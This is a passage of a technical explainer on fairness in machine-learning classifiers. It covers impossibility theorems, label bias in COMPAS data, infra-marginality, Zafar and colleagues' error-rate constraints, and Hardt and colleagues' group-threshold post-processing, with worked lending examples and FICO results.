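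If being flagged adds 12 months to a sentence, ProPublica's false positive rates of 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants mean that Black defendants who would not reoffend serve about 2.6 months more, on average, than white defendants who would not.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without assuming any cutoff. They consider three conditions. Calibration within groups requires, for example, that 70 percent of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7 have a positive label. Balance for the positive class requires people with positive labels to have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people with negative labels. They show that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups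 have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The 200 applicants are enough to show why. If the lender's scores are calibrated, the scores in each group must add up to the number of people who would repay, which is 60 in group 1 and 30 in group 2. Let x be the average score of people who would default and y the average score of people who would repay. If both averages are the same in the two groups, then

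40x + 60y = 60

70x + 30y = 30

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, a score that is never wrong. For an imperfect score, the imbalance can be severe. If defaulters average 0.3 in both groups, then repayers average 0.8 in group 1 by the first equation but only 0.3 in group 2 by the second, so repayers and defaulters in group 2 would have the same average score. With equal base rates, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions.

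Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to a judge's estimates as well as a program's. The researchers take no position on which condition to give up.

A classifier can satisfy equalized odds under both theorems, but it must then give up equal predictive values, so a designer cannot eliminate disparate mistreatment on all five rates. Even the overall error rate, false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) are hard to equalize together. A group's overall error rate is p × FNR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If base rates differ but FPR and FNR each match across groups, the overall rates match only if FPR equals FNR. Zafar and colleagues therefore allow the groups'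 rates to differ by up to a threshold that the designer chooses.

### When the labels are not the truth

Comparing error rates makes sense only if the labels are correct, and an arrest is not the same as an offence. Police fail to identify many offenders. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, they cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will have more arrests for the same behaviour. This is label bias, a systematic difference between the recorded label and what it is supposed to measure.

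Suppose two groups each have 100 people, 50 of whom reoffend. Police arrest 40 of the reoffenders in the heavily policed group, 20 in the other, and no innocent people. A program that predicts arrests perfectly flags only the people who were arrested. Its error rates are zero in both groups when measured against arrest records, so it shows no disparate mistreatment. But it misses 20 percent of the actual reoffenders in the heavily policed group and 60 percent in the other.

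A program that predicts offending perfectly would flag all 50 reoffenders in each group. Judged by arrest records, it would seem to have wrongly flagged 10 of the 60 people not rearrested in the heavily policed group, or 17 percent, and 30 of the 80 in the other, or 38 percent. An auditor comparing these rates would wrongly conclude that the program is biased against the less policed group.

The same problem affects Northpointe's evidence, since calibration and predictive value also depend on arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crimes, which researchers believe are less distorted than arrests for minor crimes such as drug use. That reduces the problem, but a program that predicts violence isn't much help to a judge concerned about burglary.

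Bao and colleagues (2021) list further problems with using COMPAS data to test fairness methods. According to *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), these include errors in how the file records race, racial bias in other features, and the lack of reliable ground truth for correcting the labels. Criminal history, one of the main features, also consists partly of past arrests. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* reports their advice not to use COMPAS to demonstrate new methods, since readers may mistake a technical exercise for a finding about criminal justice. Researchers haven't generally followed this advice. *Beyond Incompatibility* itself includes COMPAS results, though only for comparison with earlier work, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses the data as a case study. Zafar and colleagues had tested their method on COMPAS before the warning appeared.

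### Error rates and the distribution of risk

Even with perfect labels, unequal error rates may not be a sign of discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a fair decision-maker should apply the same standard to everyone. If detaining a defendant costs society c and preventing a crime is worth b, a court should detain people whose risk of committing one exceeds c/b, whatever their group. But this rule usually produces unequal error rates.

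Suppose the threshold is 25 percent and every defendant has a risk of either 10 or 40 percent. Half of the 100 people in one group are high-risk, compared with 20 of the 100 in the other. The court detains all the high-risk people and nobody else:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Detained (40% risk) | 50 | 20 |
| Released (10% risk) | 50 | 80 |
| Detained, would not have reoffended | 30 | 12 |
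| Released, would not have reoffended | 45 | 72 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 14% |

The court treats any two people with the same risk identically, yet its false positive rate is almost three times as high in the first group. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether the court applies a double standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold. The false positive rate averages over everyone who would not reoffend, including people far from the threshold, so it also depends on how many high-risk people each group contains.

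Corbett-Davies and Goel then estimated each Broward County defendant's risk of an arrest for violence. About 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants had such an arrest. If 25 percent is the best threshold for detention, equalizing the false positive rates requires a threshold of about 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (The paper prints these two thresholds the other way round, but its conclusions only make sense in this order.) The court would then detain some white defendants below the best threshold and release some Black defendants above it. Since most victims of violence know their attacker, Corbett-Davies and Goel expect the extra crimes to fall mainly on Black communities, so on these assumptions equalizing the rates would harm both groups.

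They also dispute Hardt and colleagues' argument that requiring equal error rates gives decision-makers a reason to collect better data about groups for which their predictions are poor. In Broward County, however, the predictions were no worse for Black defendants than for white ones, as measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend. The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white ones. A designer could equalize the false positive rates by deliberately blurring the scores of Black defendants until their AUC fell to 0.57, where 0.50 is chance.

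The false positive rate can even fall when a group's situation gets worse. If police in the example above began arresting people in the first group for minor drug offences, and brought in another 50 with a 10 percent risk of violence, the court would release all of them. The group's false positive rate would drop from 40 to 25 percent without anyone being better off, because the arrests would add 45 people who would not reoffend to the denominator.

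*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the paper, extends the criticism to many other formal definitions of fairness. It argues that enforcing them typically leads to policies that are worse by every goal under consideration. In its college admissions example, enforcing them can produce a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) tried to measure the problem and found that tightening fairness constraints reduced accuracy and increased infra-marginality in all of its datasets. The criticism has some practical importance because legislators have considered requiring equal error rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention a 2019 Idaho bill that would have required them for pretrial risk assessments but did not pass.

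The objection shows that unequal error rates don't prove a double standard, so ProPublica's figures alone cannot show that COMPAS holds Black defendants to a stricter standard. But the harm Chouldechova described doesn't depend on a double standard. In the example, the court uses the same threshold for both groups, yet 40 percent of the people in the first group who would not reoffend go to jail, compared with 14 percent in the second.

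A person's risk also depends on which features the court can observe. The 30 people wrongly detained in the first group have a risk of 40 percent only because the available features don't distinguish them from the 20 who would reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that with perfect information, both false positive rates would be zero. The gap between the rates therefore partly reflects how the harm from the court's lack of information is divided between the two groups. This supports a modest version of the incentive argument, although blurring the scores would also close the gap, so a regulator would have to check for that.

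Label bias also weakens the case for a single threshold. If police arrest 80 percent of the reoffenders in one group and 40 percent in the other, a 25 percent risk of arrest corresponds to a 31 percent risk of reoffending in the first group and a 63 percent risk in the second. Applying the same threshold for arrest risk would therefore hold the two groups to different standards for reoffending. Corbett-Davies and Goel recognize this danger, and also that detention might harm some groups more than others, which could justify different thresholds. They doubt that equalizing error rates would correct either problem, and there is no reason to expect it to, except by chance.

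The impossibility results concern how a program distributes its errors, but a court can also change the consequences of an error. In their 2016 article, Corbett-Davies and colleagues defended Northpointe's view that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, but they did not think this made ProPublica's findings acceptable. They suggested that courts consider replacing money bail with, for instance, electronic monitoring, so that a false positive would no longer put anyone in jail, even though the false positive rates would still be unequal.

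## Training a classifier under disparate-mistreatment constraints

A designer who wants equal error rates can require them during training, much as the covariance constraint requires roughly equal decision rates. Zafar and colleagues developed a method for this in the 2017 paper that introduced disparate mistreatment. They start from the problem that a designer would ideally solve:

minimize L(θ)

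subject to −ε ≤ P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 0) − P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 1) ≤ ε

L(θ) is again the training loss, and ε is the largest gap in overall error rates that the designer will accept. To limit the gap in false positive or false negative rates instead, the designer computes the probabilities only over people whose true labels are negative or positive, respectively.

This constraint is as hard to build into training as the 80 percent rule, for the same reasons. Zafar and colleagues again use a covariance, but now only misclassified people contribute to it.

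### Measuring errors by distance

The method writes the labels as 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Multiplying a person's label y by their signed distance s from the boundary then gives a positive number if the classifier is right about them and a negative number if it is wrong. The quantity

g = min(0, y × s)

is zero for everyone whom the classifier gets right. For everyone else, it is minus their distance from the boundary. A borrower who would repay and has s = 2 contributes 0, while one who would repay and has s = −2 contributes −2. So does a future defaulter whom the lender approves at s = 2.

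Two variants pick out one kind of error each:

false positives: g = min(0, (1 − y)/2 × y × s)

false negatives: g = min(0, (1 + y)/2 × y × s)

The factor (1 − y)/2 is 1 for people with negative labels and 0 for the rest, and (1 + y)/2 does the reverse. The designer then limits the covariance between g and the protected attribute:

−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) gᵢ ≤ c

To equalize both error rates, the designer adds one such constraint for each rate. As before, z appears only in the constraint, so the trained classifier can make decisions without it. The proxy also has the same weakness as before, because one person far on the wrong side of the decision boundary can offset several who are just over it.

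Another flaw in the 2017 formula is that it averages g over everyone in a group, while a false positive rate averages only over people with negative labels. In the 200-applicant example, the lender wrongly approved 8 people in group 1 and 7 in group 2. If all of them are at a distance of 1 from the boundary, the average of g is −0.08 in group 1 and −0.07 in group 2, and the covariance is only −0.0025. With one fewer false positive in group 1, the covariance would be zero, but the false positive rates would still be 17.5 and 10 percent, because group 1 has only 40 people who would default and group 2 has 70.

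In their 2019 journal version, Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier formula doesn't fully remove the gap when base rates differ, and calculate the false-positive covariance over only the people with negative labels. For the lender's original decisions, the two averages become −0.2 and −0.1, and the covariance becomes −0.023, about nine times as large as before.

### Solving the problem by repeated linearization

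The new constraint is easier to handle than the error rates themselves, but it is still not convex. Splitting the sum by group shows why. Leaving out the constant 1/N, and with n₁ and n₂ for the sizes of the groups, the upper limit is

(n₂/N) Σ g (over group 1) − (n₁/N) Σ g (over group 2) ≤ c

In a linear model, y × s is a linear function of the weights. Taking the smaller of that and zero gives a function that rises in a straight line and then levels off, which makes it concave, like an upside-down bowl. The first sum is therefore concave, and the second becomes convex because of its minus sign. (Both papers call g convex, but this slip is harmless, since the difference of two concave functions is also the difference of two convex ones.)

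Problems of this type can be extremely hard to solve. They include versions of the travelling salesman problem, and methods guaranteed to find the best solution can be slow, according to *Disciplined Convex-Concave Programming* (Shen, Diamond and colleagues, 2016). Shen and colleagues instead provide a heuristic, and software that checks whether a problem has the right form and then solves it automatically.

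The heuristic replaces the concave part of each constraint with its tangent at the current solution, which leaves a convex problem. The software solves that problem, takes a new tangent at the new solution and solves again. The tangent of g equals y × s for each person whom the current boundary misclassifies and zero for everyone else. In effect, the algorithm holds the list of misclassified people in group 1 fixed, finds the best boundary for that list, updates the list and repeats. For the lower limit, −c, it holds the list for group 2 fixed instead.

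A tangent to a concave function never lies below the function, so any boundary that satisfies the frozen constraint also satisfies the real one. The frozen problem may have no solution at first, because the starting boundary can be far from fair. The algorithm therefore allows violations but adds a penalty for them to the loss, and raises the penalty each round up to a maximum.

The solution this process reaches depends on its starting point. In one of Shen and colleagues' tests, recovering a binary signal from noise, the heuristic did about as well as a much slower solver that finds the global optimum. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the heuristic will do as well when training classifiers. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may not be the global optimum and that its trade-off between loss and covariance may not be Pareto optimal. They also could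 not offer the reverse formulation, which minimizes unfairness for a given loss, because standard convex-concave software did not support it.

### When one constraint helps with the other error

Zafar and colleagues first tested the method on three artificial populations, each with 10,000 people described by two features. Every combination of group and label had 2,500 people, so the two groups had equal base rates and the flaw in the 2017 formula made no difference.

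In the first population, people with positive labels looked the same in both groups, but in one group, people with negative labels were hard to tell apart from those with positive labels. Ordinary logistic regression was 85 percent accurate. Its false negative rate was 14 percent in both groups, but its false positive rate was 25 percent in one group and 6 percent in the other. Constraining the false positive rates reduced the gap from 19 points to 2 and lowered accuracy to 80 percent.

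The false negative rates remained equal between the groups, but that does not show whether they changed. Zafar and colleagues reported the rates themselves when they repeated the experiment in 2019. The false negative rate had risen from 15 percent to about 24 percent in both groups, and the better-off group's false positive rate had risen from 4 percent to 10 percent. The constraint limits only the gap between the groups' error rates, so errors can become more common in both groups.

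The other two populations had gaps in both error rates. In the table, each gap is the first group's rate minus the second's, in percentage points:

| | No constraint | False positives | False negatives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Second population** | | | | |
| Accuracy | 78% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| False positive gap | −16 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| False negative gap | 19 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Third population** | | | | |
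| Accuracy | 80% | 77% | 77% | 69% |
| False positive gap | 25 | 0 | 55 | −1 |
| False negative gap | 14 | 19 | 4 | 6 |

In the second population, the gaps in false positive and false negative rates have opposite signs. The unconstrained classifier labels too many members of one group positive, so that group has more false positives and fewer false negatives. Moving some of its members to the negative side lowers its false positive rate and raises its false negative rate, which narrows both gaps. The lender's 200 applicants show a similar pattern, with a higher false positive rate in group 1 and a higher false negative rate in group 2.

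The data for this population also explain the loss of accuracy. The two groups have the same distribution on the first feature and differ only by a constant shift on the second. A classifier that used only the first feature would therefore have equal error rates for both groups, and its accuracy, calculated from the distributions, would be about 75 percent. The constrained classifier has the same accuracy, so it seems to use little of the information in the second feature. When Zafar and colleagues let the classifier use group membership, it could correct for the shift directly. It then reached 80 percent accuracy with error-rate gaps of 2 points or less, which was better than the unconstrained classifier without that information.

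In the third population, one group is harder to classify and has more false positives and false negatives. Reducing its false negatives means approving more of its members, including more who have negative labels, so a constraint on false negatives alone widened the false positive gap from 25 points to 55. Closing both gaps lowered accuracy by 11 points, because the algorithm can't make the harder group easier to classify and has to make the classifier worse for the easier group instead.

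The 2019 repeat of this experiment went much worse. Accuracy fell from 81 to 58 percent, and the classifier predicted the positive class for about 90 percent of people. The corrected formula can't explain the difference, because with equal base rates it changes only the scale of the covariance. The cause may be a different threshold, random sample or stopping point for the solver. The 2017 run found a boundary with 69 percent accuracy and gaps of 1 and 6 points, so the 2019 result was probably far from the best available.

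### The COMPAS experiment

Zafar and colleagues tested their method on real data for 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS file. They predicted rearrest within two years from age, sex, race, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony. They split the data in half at random five times, trained on one half and tested on the other, and averaged the results.

The unconstrained classifier was 66.8 percent accurate. Its false positive rate was 35 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants, and its false negative rate was 31 percent for Black defendants and 61 percent for white defendants. COMPAS had nearly the same pattern of errors.

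They compared their constraints with two alternatives. One was the method of Hardt and colleagues, which applies different thresholds to the two groups' scores. The other was a simple baseline of their own, which retrains the classifier with heavier and heavier penalties on the errors of the group with the higher error rate. The table shows the results when each method tried to equalize both error rates, together with those of the 2019 repeat, which used 70 percent of the data for training. The gaps are Black defendants' rates minus white defendants', in percentage points:

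| | Accuracy, 2017 | False positive gap | False negative gap | Accuracy, 2019 | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 66.8% | 18 | −30 | 66.4% | 18 | −29 |
| Covariance constraints | 66.1% | 3 | −11 | 65.4% | −2 | −3 |
| Heavier penalties | 66.0% | 1 | −9 | 61.5% | −19 | 13 |
| Hardt and colleagues | 64.5% | −1 | −1 | 63.2% | 2 | 1 |

According to the 2017 abstract, the method avoids disparate mistreatment "often at a small cost in terms of accuracy". The loss of 0.7 points is small, about 18 more errors in a test set of 2,639 people, but more than a third of the false negative gap remained. Hardt and colleagues' method nearly eliminated both gaps but lost 2.3 points of accuracy.

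Predicting that nobody would be rearrested is right 53 percent of the time, and the features add only about 14 points to that. The thresholds lost 2.3 points of accuracy, about a sixth of that gain. In 2017, the simple penalties did as well as the covariance constraints, so the first experiment gave no reason to prefer the more elaborate method. In 2019, however, the penalties overshot badly and reversed both gaps.

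In 2017, Zafar and colleagues attributed the remaining gaps to the small training set, which makes the covariance hard to estimate. The flawed formula may also have contributed, since the base rates are 52 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If misclassified people in both groups are equally far from the boundary on average, zero covariance under the old formula allows a false positive rate about 1.3 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and a false negative rate about 1.3 times as high for white defendants. The remaining gaps were in those directions. With the new formula and more training data, the constraints came close to parity and reduced accuracy by one point. This is better evidence than the original experiment that the constraints reduce accuracy only slightly.

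All of these classifiers used race, so the COMPAS results don't show how much accuracy is lost by also avoiding disparate treatment. The 2019 paper therefore includes a second dataset, on pedestrians whom the New York police stopped in 2012 on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Only 3 percent had one, so Zafar and colleagues kept everyone who was armed and an equal number of people who weren't, 5,832 in total. The positive class is "unarmed", and a classifier that guesses at random is right half the time.

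Unconstrained logistic regression was 75.1 percent accurate, with gaps of 27 and −12 points. Under both constraints, a classifier that could use race was 72.6 percent accurate, with gaps of 7 points each. One that could not use race was 64.2 percent accurate, with gaps of 5 and 4 points. Avoiding both disparate treatment and disparate mistreatment therefore lowered accuracy by 11 points, more than 40 percent of the unconstrained classifier's gain over guessing.

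Surprisingly, the unconstrained classifier wrongly flagged 31 percent of unarmed white people but only 19 percent of unarmed Black people. This happened because police had found weapons on 15 percent of the white people they stopped but only 3 percent of the Black people. The data cover only people the police stopped, so equal error rates here would not mean equal treatment of pedestrians in general.

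Cardoso, Meira and colleagues (2019) got less favourable results in *A framework for benchmarking discrimination-aware models in machine learning*, where they trained classifiers on artificial records modelled on real datasets and tested them on the originals. On Census Income, with no extra bias added to the records, the two constraints together reduced the false positive gap from 6.5 points to 4.1 and the false negative gap from 10.5 to 1.5 in absolute size. On COMPAS, the gaps were larger with the constraints (10.6 and 16.8 points) than without any fairness method (1.2 and 4.6). But the classifier without a fairness method was a decision tree, and Zafar and colleagues' constraints apply to a different type of model, so the comparison mixes the effect of the constraints with the effect of changing the model.

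### Letting groups prefer their own treatment

Both kinds of parity can make a group worse off without helping anyone, as decision-rate parity did in the Bank experiment. In *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) proposed two weaker conditions that would prevent this or make it unnecessary. The two conditions depend on a group's benefit, B, the share of its members who receive the favourable decision.

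Preferred treatment applies when each group has its own classifier. It requires that no group would gain by swapping:

B₁(classifier 1) ≥ B₁(classifier 2)

B₂(classifier 2) ≥ B₂(classifier 1)

Preferred treatment applies to groups what economists call envy-freeness, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's share. Preferred impact requires every group to benefit at least as much as it would under a classifier that satisfies parity. This condition comes from bargaining theory, in which two parties divide a surplus and fall back on a fixed arrangement, here parity, if they can't agree.

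The benefit can also be the share of deserving people who get the favourable decision, such as the share of defendants who get bail among those who would not reoffend. Parity then means equal error rates for those people across groups. The experiments, however, used the simpler definition, so their results are about decision rates.

Separate classifiers can help both groups when different features are informative for each. Suppose income predicts repayment well for women and poorly for men, while the reverse is true of length of employment. A single classifier fitted mainly to women would judge men by income, which predicts their repayment poorly. Two classifiers could approve more good borrowers of both sexes, and neither group would prefer the other's classifier.

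To train such classifiers, Zafar and colleagues replace the number of approved people with the sum of their distances from the boundary, Σ max(0, s). The result is another convex-concave problem, with the same lack of guarantees and the same sensitivity to people far from the boundary. On 20,000 artificial records, it gave these results:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers, no constraint | 87% |
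| Preferred treatment | 87% |
| Preferred impact | 76% |
| Parity | 57% |

The parity classifier could not use group membership to make decisions, while the other methods used a separate classifier for each group. Their improvement over parity therefore comes from both a weaker fairness condition and extra information.

On COMPAS, Census Income and the New York police stops, classifiers trained for preferred treatment were about as accurate as unconstrained ones. Those trained for preferred impact were more accurate than those trained for parity, with the largest gain on the police data. Requiring both conditions gave slightly lower accuracy than parity on Census Income. But a single classifier with equal decision rates satisfies both conditions, so the best classifier under them should be at least as accurate as the best one under parity. Zafar and colleagues suspect that splitting the records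 between two classifiers left each with too few to learn from. The heuristic solver may also have missed a better solution.

Accuracy is high under preferred treatment because the condition requires very little. In the artificial data, it held with approval rates of 20 and 84 percent. Any single classifier that ignores group membership satisfies it, because the groups have no separate classifiers to swap. Such a classifier would satisfy it for the lender with 200 applicants, even with approval rates of 62 and 28 percent and false negative rates of 10 and 30 percent.

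Preferred impact requires more, but how much more depends on the parity classifier used as the fallback. On the Bank data, the unconstrained classifier gave both groups at least as many positive predictions as the parity classifier did, so it would pass unchanged. Leaving it unchanged makes sense if the aim is to avoid harming one group without benefiting the other, but it doesn't help a group that started with a low rate. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that parity may be the better goal in some settings.

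Neither condition protects individuals. A woman may be better off under the men's classifier even if women as a group are not. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) applies the idea to individuals. It presents the absence of envy as an alternative to Dwork and colleagues' similarity requirement, with the advantage that nobody has to define similarity. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) keeps the similarity requirement but allows departures from it that the affected people would prefer, and makes the same exception to decision-rate parity.

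### False discovery and false omission rates

Zafar and colleagues' method covers three of the five error rates. In both 2017 and 2019, they left the false discovery rate and the false omission rate for future work. These two are harder because their denominators change during training. The number of people approved depends on where the boundary is, while the number who would default is fixed by the data.

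Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, found a way around this. If the designer sets a fixed limit for each group's rate, multiplying both sides by the denominator removes the fraction. Suppose the lender wants a false discovery rate of at most 20 percent in each group. This is the same as requiring

false positives − 0.2 × people approved ≤ 0

Each approved defaulter now adds 0.8 to the total and each approved repayer subtracts 0.2, so the condition is linear in the decisions. For group 2, the total is 7 × 0.8 − 21 × 0.2 = 1.4, which breaks the limit. For group 1, it is 8 × 0.8 − 54 × 0.2 = −4.4, well within the limit. To make the groups' rates similar without choosing a limit in advance, the algorithm solves the problem for a series of limits and keeps the most accurate result.

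Celis and colleagues measured success by dividing the lower group false discovery rate by the higher one, so 1 means the rates are equal. On German Credit, their method reached 0.99 and the best alternative 0.85. Census Income is a poor test because the ratio was already 0.84 without any constraint. On COMPAS, their method reached about 0.80, while Hardt and colleagues' thresholds, which were not designed to equalize false discovery rates, reached 0.98. Celis and colleagues attribute their weak result to the simple statistical model they used to estimate each person's probabilities. When they constrained both the false discovery rate and the decision rate on Census Income, accuracy fell to 44 percent, below the 75 percent achieved by predicting a low income for everyone.

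Even with perfect estimates, these constraints can have perverse effects. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann (2022) derived the most profitable decision rule when groups must have the same positive predictive value, which is one minus the false discovery rate. The rule sets a threshold for each group, but sometimes it is an upper threshold, so a lender approves the members least likely to repay and refuses those most likely to. Suppose 80 of a group's 100 applicants would repay and the required predictive value is 75 percent. Approving everyone gives 80 percent, which is too high. If 20 of the applicants are certain to repay, the lender can meet the target by refusing them, which leaves 60 repayers among the 80 approved.

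Equalizing the false omission rate as well requires more complicated rules. Baumann's *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) first finds each group's best rule for a given predictive value, then changes the rule for at least one group until the false omission rates match. The changed rule is no longer a simple threshold, so it can refuse a more promising applicant and approve a less promising one from the same group. Baumann finds that this unfairness within groups affects all groups but one.

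Equalizing both predictive value and false omission rate can also widen other differences between the groups. Suppose the lender's predictive value were 75 percent and its false omission rate 20 percent in both groups. With base rates of 60 percent in group 1 and 30 percent in group 2, it would have to approve about 73 percent of group 1 and 18 percent of group 2. It would then refuse 9 percent of the good borrowers in group 1 and 55 percent of those in group 2.

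## Adjusting a finished classifier with separate group thresholds

In the 2017 COMPAS experiment, the method of Hardt and colleagues came closest to equal error rates. It leaves a trained classifier as it is and changes some of its decisions afterwards, using a different rule for each group. This post-processing works even on a commercial program whose inner workings are secret, because it needs only a sample of people with their groups, their true labels and the program's decisions or scores. Adjusting decisions for new applicants also requires knowing their groups, which may be unlawful in some settings.

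### Reversing decisions at random

Hardt and colleagues call the adjusted classifier a derived predictor. It decides from the original decision and the person's group alone, with the help of a random number if necessary. For the lender with 200 applicants, it has two settings in each group: the share k of approvals that it keeps and the share r of refusals that it reverses. The original classifier approved 90 percent of group 1's good borrowers and 20 percent of its future defaulters, so group 1's new rates are

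true positive rate = 0.9k + 0.1r

false positive rate = 0.2k + 0.8r

For group 2, the corresponding formulas are 0.7k + 0.3r and 0.1k + 0.9r. Setting k and r to 0 or 1 gives four extreme policies for each group, here with the false positive rate first and the true positive rate second:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Keep every decision | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.7) |
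| Reverse every decision | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.3) |
| Approve everyone | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

These points are the corners of a polygon when the true positive rate is plotted against the false positive rate. Intermediate values of k and r reach every point inside the polygon, and no derived predictor can reach a point outside it. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie inside or on the edge of each group's polygon.

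The best points are on the upper edges, where the true positive rate is as high as possible for a given false positive rate. Group 1's upper edge runs from the origin to (0.2, 0.9), so along it the true positive rate is 4.5 times the false positive rate. Group 2's upper edge runs from the origin to (0.1, 0.7), after which the true positive rate rises by a third of a point for each point of false positive rate. The two edges cross at a false positive rate of 0.16 and a true positive rate of 0.72. To reach this point, the lender keeps each approval in group 1 with probability 0.8 and reverses each refusal in group 2 with probability 1/15. It leaves all other decisions unchanged.

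With more groups or unequal costs, the best point is harder to see on a chart, but it is still easy to compute. The applicants include 110 future defaulters and 90 good borrowers, so under equalized odds the expected number of errors is

110 × false positive rate + 90 × (1 − true positive rate)

This is a linear function of the four settings, and the fairness conditions are linear equations in them, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. At the crossing point, the total is 17.6 + 25.2 = 42.8 errors, and accuracy falls from 85 to 78.6 percent.

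The lender can impose equal opportunity or decision-rate parity in the same way. The table shows the average number of people approved under the most accurate adjustment for each criterion:

| | Group 1, would repay | Group 1, would not | Group 2, would repay | Group 2, would not | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 54 | 8 | 21 | 7 | 85% |
| Equal opportunity | 42 | 6.2 | 21 | 7 | 79.9% |
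| Equalized odds | 43.2 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 11.2 | 78.6% |
| Decision-rate parity | 24.4 | 3.6 | 21 | 7 | 72.4% |

A lender that accepts some inequality loses less accuracy. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) give a version of the linear program that allows a gap of a chosen size. If the lender allows gaps of up to 10 percentage points in both rates, it only has to lower group 1's true positive rate to 0.8, and accuracy is 82.4 percent.

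### Moving the thresholds

A lender that has kept its classifier's scores can do much better than one that reverses decisions at random. Suppose that of the 13 highest-scoring people it refused in group 2, 6 would repay and 7 would not. Lowering group 2's threshold to lend to these 13 raises that group's true positive rate to 27/30 = 0.9 and its false positive rate to 14/70 = 0.2, the same as group 1's rates. The lender now satisfies equalized odds with 31 errors instead of 30, an accuracy of 84.5 percent, and nobody in group 1 loses a loan.

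Hardt and colleagues find such thresholds using each group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the false and true positive rates for every possible threshold. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the threshold is too high for anyone to pass, to (1, 1), where everyone passes. Separate thresholds can give two groups the same false and true positive rates only where their curves meet. Often the curves meet only at these endpoints, because the score predicts better for one group at every threshold in between.

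The lender can again use randomization. Within a group, it picks two thresholds, approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one and draws lots for those in between. By varying the thresholds and the odds of the lottery, it can reach any point between the group's curve and the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where decisions are no better than guesses. The points available to every group are those under the lowest curve, so the group for which the score predicts worst sets the limit for all. Equal opportunity is less demanding. If the scores are fine-grained enough, one threshold per group achieves it without a lottery.

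One objection to the lottery is that two people in the same group with the same score can receive different decisions. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, consider this ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

Accuracy also depends on where the lottery applies. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) first chooses the best pair of error rates for each group and then randomizes to reach them. It criticizes an earlier method that flips decisions around a threshold fixed at each group's median score, because that method may not be able to reach the best pair. The lender has the same problem when it works from its original decisions, and its accuracy is 78.6 percent instead of 84.5 percent.

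Thresholds fitted to a few people can also be badly wrong. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluated ThresholdOptimizer, a program that chooses group thresholds, in eight settings with 21 combinations of data and model. Large gaps in decision rates usually shrank. In one census dataset, the gap grew from 30 to 37 percentage points, but it fell to 8 among groups with at least 30 people in the test set. A model of Lending Club loans that was already nearly fair became less fair, and this result held up under further checks. A designer therefore needs to measure the gaps again after the adjustment, on people whose records were not used to choose the thresholds.

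### The FICO study

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 2003 credit scores for 301,536 people. The scores, which they treated as FICO scores, ranged from 300 to 850. They counted as a defaulter anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months, and compared four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white.

American lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates. At that score, 82 percent of people did not default on any account. Hardt and colleagues therefore imagined a lender that breaks even at 82 percent, for whom a loan to a defaulter costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a missed good customer. They then found the most profitable thresholds under each criterion:

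| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Best threshold for each group, no fairness condition | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Decision-rate parity | 69.8% |

A single threshold gives up almost no profit, but among people who would not default, it makes qualifying much harder for Black people than for white or Asian people. Decision-rate parity reverses this disadvantage and reduces profit by 30 percent, while equal opportunity eliminates the disadvantage with less than a quarter of that loss.

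Equalized odds costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predict default best for white people. Under equal opportunity, the lender can use that extra accuracy to turn away more white defaulters. Equalized odds forbids this because white defaulters would then be refused more often than defaulters in other groups, so the lender has to classify every group as poorly as the one whose defaults are hardest to predict. The lender also lends more cautiously, which makes loans slightly harder to get for good borrowers of every race.

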